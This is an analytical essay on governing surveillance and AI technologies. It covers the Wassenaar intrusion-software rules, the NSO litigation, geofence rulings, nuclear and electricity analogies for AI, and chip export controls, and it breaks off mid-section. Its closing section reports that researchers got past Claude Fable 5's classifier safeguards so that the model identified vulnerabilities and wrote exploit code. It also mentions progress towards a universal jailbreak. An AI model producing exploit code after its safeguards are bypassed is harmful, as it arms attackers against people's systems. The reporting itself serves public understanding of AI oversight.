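According to Omanovic (2013), in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*, the British proposal used the term "offensive cyber tools". The members settled on a more neutral term, "intrusion software", and put the new controls on their dual-use list. They defined it as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that also extracts data, changes data or makes the device run outside instructions.

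The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver and communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself. If they had, anyone who flew abroad with an infected phone might have been exporting a controlled item. Privacy International, a British campaign group, cautiously welcomed the decision.

The definition depends on what a program does, and security researchers write programs that do the same things. A researcher who finds a flaw usually proves it is real by writing a short program, called an exploit, that takes advantage of it. Companies also hire specialists to break into their own networks, which is called penetration testing.

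In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in the Federal Register to carry out the Wassenaar decision. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. The department said the controls would cover penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities. It also planned to refuse most licence applications for products that could attack zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

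If a researcher in Texas had found a flaw in a German company's hospital software and privately sent the company an exploit to prove it, that report could have counted under the draft as an export of technology for developing intrusion software. Showing the exploit to an Indian colleague in the same office could have been a "deemed export". Posting the details online, where criminals could also read them, would have needed no licence because published information was exempt. The same exemption made it hard to redact Ron Fouchier's bird-flu paper.

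The EFF objected that researchers use the same tools to prove that a flaw exists as sellers use to build an exploit for the market, and that the only difference is that sellers charge for the result. Citing a clarification that the department issued in June, Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) maintained that the draft did not restrict research into exploits or even their sale. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied that the clarification had left the text as broad and vague as before. The critics had the stronger case, because the department had itself listed vulnerability research among the things it meant to control, and a researcher facing criminal penalties would be unwise to rely on a web page of answers when the rule was worded differently.

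The department received almost 300 comments and dropped the draft. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 and got the shared text changed, though the department could have rewritten only the American rule. The EFF noted that Britain had carried out the same agreement more narrowly. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three changes. The controls on hardware and software now referred to "command and control", the systems an operator uses to direct infected devices. A note excluded technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Another excluded products that only deliver ordinary software updates.

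The US Commerce Department adopted the new text in October 2021, with a licence exception that allows most sales without an application. The rule took effect in March 2022.

| Export from the United States | 2015 draft | Rule since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing product to a French bank | Licence | No licence |
| Private report of a flaw to a German software company | Possibly a licence | Not controlled |
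| Penetration-testing product to the Saudi police | Licence | Licence |
| Penetration-testing product to a French firm known to plan break-ins without permission | Licence | Licence |

The repaired rule depends mainly on who the buyer is and whether the owner of the target computer has agreed. A hired tester and a spy may run the same code, but only the tester has the owner's permission. The 2015 draft put both in one category because it treated their shared technique as the relevant similarity.

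Commerce received only 12 comments on the new version. According to the Federal Register (2022), the department expected about 170 extra licence applications a year, with total paperwork costs of $2,520. One commenter called that figure a gross underestimate. Another, a company, objected that exporters would have to check whether security researchers were working for a government before contacting them, but the department deliberately kept that requirement. It also closed a loophole that would have let exporters add encryption to a hacking tool and sell it under the more generous exception for encryption products.

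More than eight years passed between the first definition and the final rule. It also had little effect on NSO, the company that worried people most, because the rule covers exports from the United States and NSO sells from Israel.

### Pegasus as a defence export

Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, but New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that its export law refers to the Wassenaar lists "as periodically updated". The 2013 additions therefore applied there immediately. NSO also needs approval from Israel's Defence Ministry to sell Pegasus to a foreign agency, much as an arms manufacturer needs approval to sell a missile abroad.

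Treating Pegasus as a weapon gave the Israeli state a veto over its customers but did not oblige the state to use that veto to protect journalists. Governments have long used arms sales to win friends, and *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences in the same way, including with Gulf states whose support it wanted. NSO could also point to government approval when critics asked why a particular customer had the software. People who compare surveillance tools to weapons usually want tighter control, but in this case the comparison also brought in the diplomacy of the arms trade.

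### The American blacklist

In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. That November the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, along with another Israeli company, Candiru, and two other firms. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that the listing came with a "presumption of denial", so an American company that wants to sell controlled technology to NSO should expect to be denied a licence.

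The listing left open whether spyware is a weapon. It was a judgment about the company, and it restricted what NSO could buy, not what it could sell. NSO replied that its technology supported American security "by preventing terrorism and crime", according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021). NSO was defending spyware as police equipment, but it did not answer the department's complaint, which was about whom its customers had spied on.

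In March 2023, President Biden added a second measure, an executive order that barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments have abused. The order treated the government as a customer that could buy from other vendors.

Both measures initially survived the change of president. In May 2025 officials told reporters that the Trump administration would keep NSO on the list and would not rescind the order (Stars and Stripes, 2025). That November NSO appointed David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, as its president. Friedman called the blacklisting political and promised to get it lifted (Kahana, 2025, *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*). By then, a group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds had agreed to take over the company. Tech Policy Press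 points out that the Entity List is aimed at foreign companies, so an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant even if the US government never reversed it. NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

### Hacking, in the eyes of a court

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's systems to send Pegasus to about 1,400 people. NSO argued that it acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity from lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2021. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court held that the federal statute on immunity protects foreign states and rules out immunity for private companies that work for them.

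With that defence gone, the case depended on ordinary computer law. The federal anti-hacking statute prohibits getting into a computer without permission, and it has no exception for companies that supply foreign police forces, however dangerous the target. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken that law, a similar Californian one and WhatsApp's terms of service.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, leaving a total of $4,447,190, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

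The injunction probably worried NSO more than the damages did. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company's warning that such an order could "force NSO out of business", though NSO had reason to exaggerate because it wanted the order suspended. Hamilton refused to suspend it in December 2025. NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction, and outside groups filed briefs in May 2026.

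Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of violating it by sending people malicious links, according to *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October Hamilton found the evidence insufficient and declined to hold NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had connected 23 new accounts to NSO but did not fully explain how. WhatsApp feared that a full explanation would help spyware makers hide better, and Hamilton considered withholding it a "calculated risk". Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 to avoid exposing its security methods.

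A licensing office can refuse an application on suspicion alone, but WhatsApp had to produce clear and convincing proof, and the best proof was information it needed to keep secret. Individual victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed, for the second time, a lawsuit by journalists from El Faro, a news organisation in Central America. Their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute plan to appeal.

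### A code of conduct for buyers

In February 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to limit the misuse of what they call "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The phrase covers spyware, hacking for hire and the trade in exploits. In April 2025 more than twenty governments backed a code of practice for states. The code accepts that police and intelligence agencies may have legitimate uses for these tools, and asks governments to supervise their own agencies, control exports and avoid suppliers that behave irresponsibly.

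The code comes closest to treating spyware as police equipment, which the state may own but must account for. It includes the protection for security research that was missing from the 2015 American draft. However, the code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the governments that first backed it. Governments that spy on journalists can decline to sign, and signing requires little change from those that already supervise their police.

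### What changed the sellers' behaviour

Of these measures, the blacklisting has the best evidence of an effect. Stars and Stripes reported that it had significantly hurt NSO's finances and made the company something of a business outcast. The office of Rep. Summer Lee, a Democrat who opposes restoring NSO to favour, also describes a severe decline after the listing, followed by heavy spending on lobbying. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. The Israeli government also seems to have responded. Within weeks of the listing, the Israeli press reported that the Defence Ministry had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

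The listing was one of several pressures on NSO, which was also dealing with the scandal, lawsuits and earlier debts. But Israel's defence-export rules had been in place for years while NSO sold to the customers that caused the trouble, so calling Pegasus a weapon was evidently not enough to make Israel refuse those sales. Losing American suppliers, buyers and goodwill gave both the company and the Israeli government a reason to change.

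That kind of pressure can fade when an administration loses interest. The Treasury has lifted sanctions on people tied to Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware, which The Record calls a stark reversal of the Biden administration's policy. In 2025 the US immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, a spyware company founded in Israel. Pressure on one company also leaves many others in business. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware market across 42 countries, and the council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025) found that the number of known American investors had grown sharply.

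### Facial recognition as plutonium

Luke Stark, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the 2019 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* that facial recognition is harmful by its nature, because it reduces faces to numbers and so encourages people to sort one another by race and gender. Stark concluded that the technology's few legitimate uses cannot justify the danger, and that governments should restrict it as tightly as plutonium.

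Opponents of bans, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied that the most accurate systems show little racial bias and that governments should regulate particular uses. That addresses concerns about false matches, but Stark's objection applies to accurate systems too. The stronger reply is that plutonium is toxic whoever holds it, whereas a phone that recognises its owner's face harms hardly anyone. Governments also cannot guard facial recognition as they guard plutonium, because it is as easy to copy as encryption software.

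In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. The comparison cannot have prompted the ban, because a city supervisor had introduced the bill in January, before the essay came out. The ban was too broad, since city employees carried newer iPhones, which unlock by recognising a face. The city amended the law that December. Like Commerce's 2015 draft, the first version defined what it restricted by technique and so covered a harmless use.

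Portland, Oregon, extended its ban on facial recognition to private businesses in 2020. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 but allowed it again in 2022 for investigating violent crime. Virginia all but prohibited local police from using it in 2021, then allowed it under state standards a year later. In both places, officials who wanted help solving crimes prevailed over supporters of a ban. Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. Unlike rules on plutonium, these laws don't control possession of the software.

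### Location records as paperwork or as a tail

Mobile phone companies record which masts a phone connects to, and over time these records show where its owner has been. American police long treated them as ordinary business records. The Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine in the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Under this doctrine, people who give information to a company generally lose their constitutional protection against the government obtaining it.

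Investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the records to an ankle monitor attached to the phone's user. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought they were no different from other business records, because the phone company made and owned them. Both descriptions were accurate, but the majority relied on the one that took account of what the police could learn. It limited its ruling to records covering seven days or more.

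The next case tested how far that reasoning went. A robber took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union in May 2019, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to identify the phones that had been near the building around that time, which led them to Okello Chatrie. In 2024 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the police had not carried out a search, because Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google and the data covered only two hours. The full appeals court reheard the case and also ruled against Chatrie in April 2025, though its judges disagreed about the reasons.

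On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the full court's decision 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data. According to the law firm ZwillGen's analysis, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the ruling significantly extends *Carpenter* because it protects even two hours of data that a user has shared with a company.

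The police in Chatrie's case did have a warrant. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and whether the police had good enough grounds for it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Chatrie's conviction may therefore still stand.

Google had already announced, in December 2023, that it would start storing users' location history on their own phones instead of its servers, which would leave it with little to hand over in response to a geofence warrant. The ruling therefore matters more for other companies that still hold such data. Government agencies have also bought location data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps and sell it to advertisers. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a purchase, so agencies can still argue that a record anyone may buy is an ordinary business record.

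## Is AI more like nuclear weapons, electricity or published research?

Matthijs Maas's catalogue for the Institute for Law & AI lists 55 analogies for AI, while the Supreme Court justices who ruled on phone location records had two descriptions to choose between. Some of the analogies describe what AI is (a brain, a black box) or how it works ("autocomplete on steroids"). Others describe how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Maas puts both nuclear weapons and "the new electricity" among the analogies for what AI is used for.

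Some of the 55 analogies could decide lawsuits. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that the generators keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A judge who accepts the collage analogy will look for copying, while one who accepts the inspector analogy may find that copyright law allows the training.

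The catalogue's summary does not list published research, although that comparison recurs in the debate over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. The same month he and two colleagues proposed a similar body for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the agency as a guide.

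The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear power and inspects civil reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to build them. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls these inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and credits the agency with helping to reverse several countries' violations, though not North Korea's. Chatham House also counted Iran as a success so far, a judgment that looks weaker since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

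Supporters of an AI counterpart argue that the possible harm is too great for governments to wait until it happens. They also think inspectors could count the specialised chips that companies need in huge numbers to train leading AI models. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects that a government can trace and stop at a border.

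*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They want governments to control where the chips go and to help protect model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A related proposal, "Chips for Peace", copies the bargain behind the IAEA. Participating countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep chips from countries that stayed out.

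Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn, a defence researcher, reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that most countries give up little under strict nuclear controls, because nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in nearly every industry. They also argue that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Finally, they argue that even a crude nuclear bomb immediately changes a country's standing, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

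The objection about ingredients is strong, though controls on nuclear material have sometimes failed too, as North Korea showed. Export controls can still gain time, as Horowitz and Kahn accept, so the practical dispute is over how much time and what governments should do with it. The argument about gradual value depends on a forecast. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues are writing mainly about that possibility. If their forecast is right, AI will have a threshold like the bomb's. Comparing today's AI more closely with uranium cannot settle whether it is right.

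Critics also say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), answers in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes over where that line was. She adds that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency, and that several people involved doubted they could stop the bomb from spreading. So the present lack of agreement about AI does not rule out a treaty. But the history also gives a reason for caution about Altman's proposal, because Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the agency, was partly an attempt to make nuclear technology respectable and to claim American leadership in it. An AI company that proposes a regulator for its own industry may have similar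 motives.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues also adapt the Cold War strategy of mutual assured destruction, under which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country seemed close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it could soon dominate them and would threaten to sabotage the project. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to race.

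Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is believable because AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most companies protect their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage would start small and become more severe if the project went on. The most serious trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

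Several analysts doubt that this would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation point out that a country that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it may as well continue. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would at least slow a determined country and make its intentions plain, and that most projections put the time between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years.

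Other critics note that MAIM lacks features that made mutual assured destruction work, such as the ability to retaliate and to know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel is only a teaching aid, and that neither ability matters because MAIM is a threat to strike early, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear program. This answers the criticism, but it means the proposal can't use the nuclear record as evidence. Under mutual assured destruction, no superpower attacked another with nuclear weapons for decades, while the closest precedent for striking early involved actual bombing. MAIM may still be better than an unregulated race, and Hendrycks and Khoja make a serious argument that rivals would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the policy.

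### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, disputes an assumption behind most of these arguments, that a comparison is only as useful as the two technologies are alike. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas.

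| Problem area | Nuclear source | An example of what researchers conclude about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated | Developers cannot rely on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the last minute |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Spending on safety can raise the risk if it leads a country to deploy immature systems sooner |
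| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors might manage to verify a treaty if they concentrate on chips |
| Safety regulation at home | Licensing and liability for nuclear power plants | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

The phrase "the nuclear analogy" is loose, as the last row shows. A writer who compares AI to a bomb wants to keep it from spreading, while one who compares it to a power station wants operators to run it safely.

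Hatz found that the nuclear comparison is useful in three ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. First, it gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, that help them say exactly how rivalry over AI would differ from the Cold War. Second, it provides warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and one study in the review concludes that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Third, because leaders took the Baruch Plan seriously, researchers can propose similarly ambitious plans for AI without seeming naive.

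The Baruch example is persuasive because its lesson concerns how rivals judge an offer, which doesn't depend on the properties of uranium. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is less impressive, since they could learn the same thing by studying AI directly. The selection of works may also favor the analogy, because Hatz kept only those that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations from it, and a researcher who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write one. The review shows how scholars use the analogy, but it did not test whether anyone who used it made better policy.

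### Electricity as a slow technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity mainly to predict how fast it will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they note that electric power did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and hired and trained people differently.

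Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for the same reasons. Companies have to turn a new model into products, and people have to change their habits. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

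"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning that society prepares to absorb harm instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It favours accident reporting rules, whistleblower protection, early warning systems, and help for people who defend computer networks. It argues that restricting who may have AI would leave a few companies in charge, so that a single leak or flaw could do great damage.

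Hendrycks and colleagues reject the electricity comparison because they worry that a country with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate the rest, an advantage that electricity never gave anyone. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this would not be enough to put it in the same class as earlier technologies. Many AI companies expect their systems to do AI research, whereas a generator cannot design a better generator. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, now says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. This fair concession makes the comparison depend on the same forecast that divides Horowitz and Kahn from Hendrycks.

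In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument, since growth and unemployment still looked ordinary, but rejected their view of the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker can use AI without reorganising a factory. It depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They cite older security software that finds flaws far faster than a person can, has been freely available for years, and became mainly a tool for defence. Their forecast for jobs therefore draws on the history of electricity, and their forecast for cyberattacks on the much shorter history of security software. They admit that schools, hospitals and small government offices, which are slow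 to fix flaws, will be at real risk.

### Electricity as a utility and a public investment

Someone who compares AI to the electricity company instead of the electric motor will reach a very different policy. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed applying parts of utility law to AI, including rules that would stop dominant suppliers from discriminating among customers. The best argument for this is that a business that builds its product on another company's model or data centre can lose everything if the supplier cuts it off or starts to compete with it.

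The usual objection is that utility rules suit a monopoly. A household cannot choose between two sets of power lines, but a business can often switch from one AI model to another. Fixed terms could also make the industry rigid while it is still changing, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor raise about regulation in general. The reply is that customers lack choice further up the supply chain, in chips and large data centres. A duty to serve makes more sense there than for chatbots. It could coexist with export controls, because utilities only have to serve their own territory, but it would be harder to combine with rules that keep dangerous models from domestic customers.

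Governments can also pay for infrastructure themselves. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and calls for public computing infrastructure and retraining for workers. University researchers have the most obvious need, since few can afford to train a large model. Chips go out of date in a few years, while a bridge lasts for decades, so the state would have to keep paying to replace them. But the power lines and buildings would last longer than the chips, and governments already accept similar replacement costs for scientific supercomputers.

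Makrehchi also uses nuclear technology as a guide to AI's most serious risks and earlier waves of computing as a guide to its markets, and considers the three comparisons complementary. They are complementary for much of policy, since a government can test models for dangerous abilities and retrain workers at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor see one conflict that compromise will not remove. Spreading AI widely protects against concentrated power but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain, and keeping AI in a few hands has the opposite effects.

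### Weights as a publication

The conflict between these analogies is sharpest over open weights, when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run. Supporters see this as sharing research, since outsiders can check the developer's statements, look for flaws and build on the work. When only a few companies have leading models, only their staff have the access needed for the most thorough safety research. Having a variety of models also limits the damage from any one flaw. In the 2000s, worms spread widely partly because so many computers ran Windows.

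The main objection to comparing model weights to published research is that a paper explains something to its readers, while weights are billions of numbers that a computer can run but no one can simply read. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, weights would have been closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion, than to the source code that programmers read and discuss. Publishers also cannot recall weights once they are released, and users can train away the safeguards.

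Researchers do study weights directly, and the Second Circuit later held that even object code can be speech, so the comparison with publishing has some basis. Kapoor and Narayanan rely more on a practical reply. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best, so banning open weights would gain little time. Enforcing a ban would also require a government office to decide which research people may publish. They recall that the United States tried to restrict encryption and gave up. That history is good evidence that software gets past controls. It is weaker evidence that openness is safe, because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, while a model that finds software flaws can also help someone attack others.

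President Biden asked the Commerce Department in an executive order to study open weights. In July 2024 its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions, though the agency did not rule them out for the future. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. In effect, this treated open weights like publications, which are allowed by default unless the government can justify restricting them. The NTIA also asked how much danger open models add to what is already available. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but policy became more favourable to open weights, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release them.

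### Which comparisons reached law

By late 2026 most of these comparisons had a counterpart in some law or institution, though often a partial one.

| AI, or a part of it, is like | Example | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| fissile material | US export licences for advanced chips | Officials can refuse a sale, but no international inspectors count the chips |
| a nuclear plant or aircraft | The UK's AI Security Institute | It tests models, but does not license them |
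| electricity | The EU AI Act of 2024 | Its strictest duties depend mostly on what people use AI for |
| infrastructure | The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | The government subsidises chip factories, which stay in private hands |
| a utility | Apparently none | AI developers still choose their customers |
| a publication | The EU AI Act's lighter duties for open models | The exemption does not cover the models that pose the greatest risks |

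*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls this mixture an "analogy trap", in which each comparison produces its own rules and the rules do not fit together. It attributes the AI Act's risk categories to the idea of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or steam. The law is compatible with that idea, but EU officials may have turned first to their existing system of product safety checks.

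Chip controls are the AI policy closest to nuclear non-proliferation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a Chinese-owned company has needed a US licence for advanced chips since November 2023, even if it receives them in another country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put the weights of some very large models under export control. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS warned cloud companies to be wary of training such models for most foreign firms, because the weights would probably leave the country. The control did not apply to published weights. Like the 2015 draft rule on hacking tools, it could have required a licence for sharing something privately with a partner in Brazil but not for posting it online. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In June 2026 it applied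 export controls directly to two AI models.

Officials have not treated chips much like bomb material. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would deny applications to export chips as advanced as Nvidia's H200 to China, and replaced it with case-by-case review. One condition was that the chips be sold commercially in the United States, which makes sense for a dual-use product but very little for plutonium.

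Remote access is a larger difference. A country cannot make a bomb from uranium stored in somebody else's warehouse, but a company can rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, train a model there and download the weights. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers, because officials fear that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

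BIS (2026) said the purpose was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Officials extended rules for goods that cross a border to a service. Michael Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in a study for RAND, stressed that physical and non-physical things pose different governance problems. A licence requirement can keep a data centre from renting out chips, but it cannot stop the spread of model weights that someone has already published.

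BIS's announcement referred to "super intelligence (SI) chips" and did not mention artificial intelligence. The wording followed President Trump, who in September had urged the United Nations to adopt the new name and said that whoever won "super intelligence" would win outright. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such terms mislead the public and derail policy. Here the new name seems to have changed the press release more than the law, since the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, still applies to "advanced computing items", the category BIS was already using before the speech.

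## What happened when the US put two AI models under export control in 2026?

Five months before the data-centre rule, the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models. For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, needed a licence to let foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Both models ran in data centres, and customers used them over the internet without receiving a copy. The order was therefore lawful only if answering a foreigner's request counted as an export.

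### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. According to S&P Global (2026), it told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing, which seemed to rule out "an FDA for AI".

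The order was partly a response to an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had given that model only to selected companies that defend computer networks, in a program called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding software flaws.

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was released to everyone and used classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. An older model answered any request that seemed to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or to be part of an attempt to copy Fable 5. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress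 towards one in a short test.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

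At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it also covered transfers to foreign nationals in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

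Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and within hours it switched both off for everyone.

### The stated reasons and the suspected one

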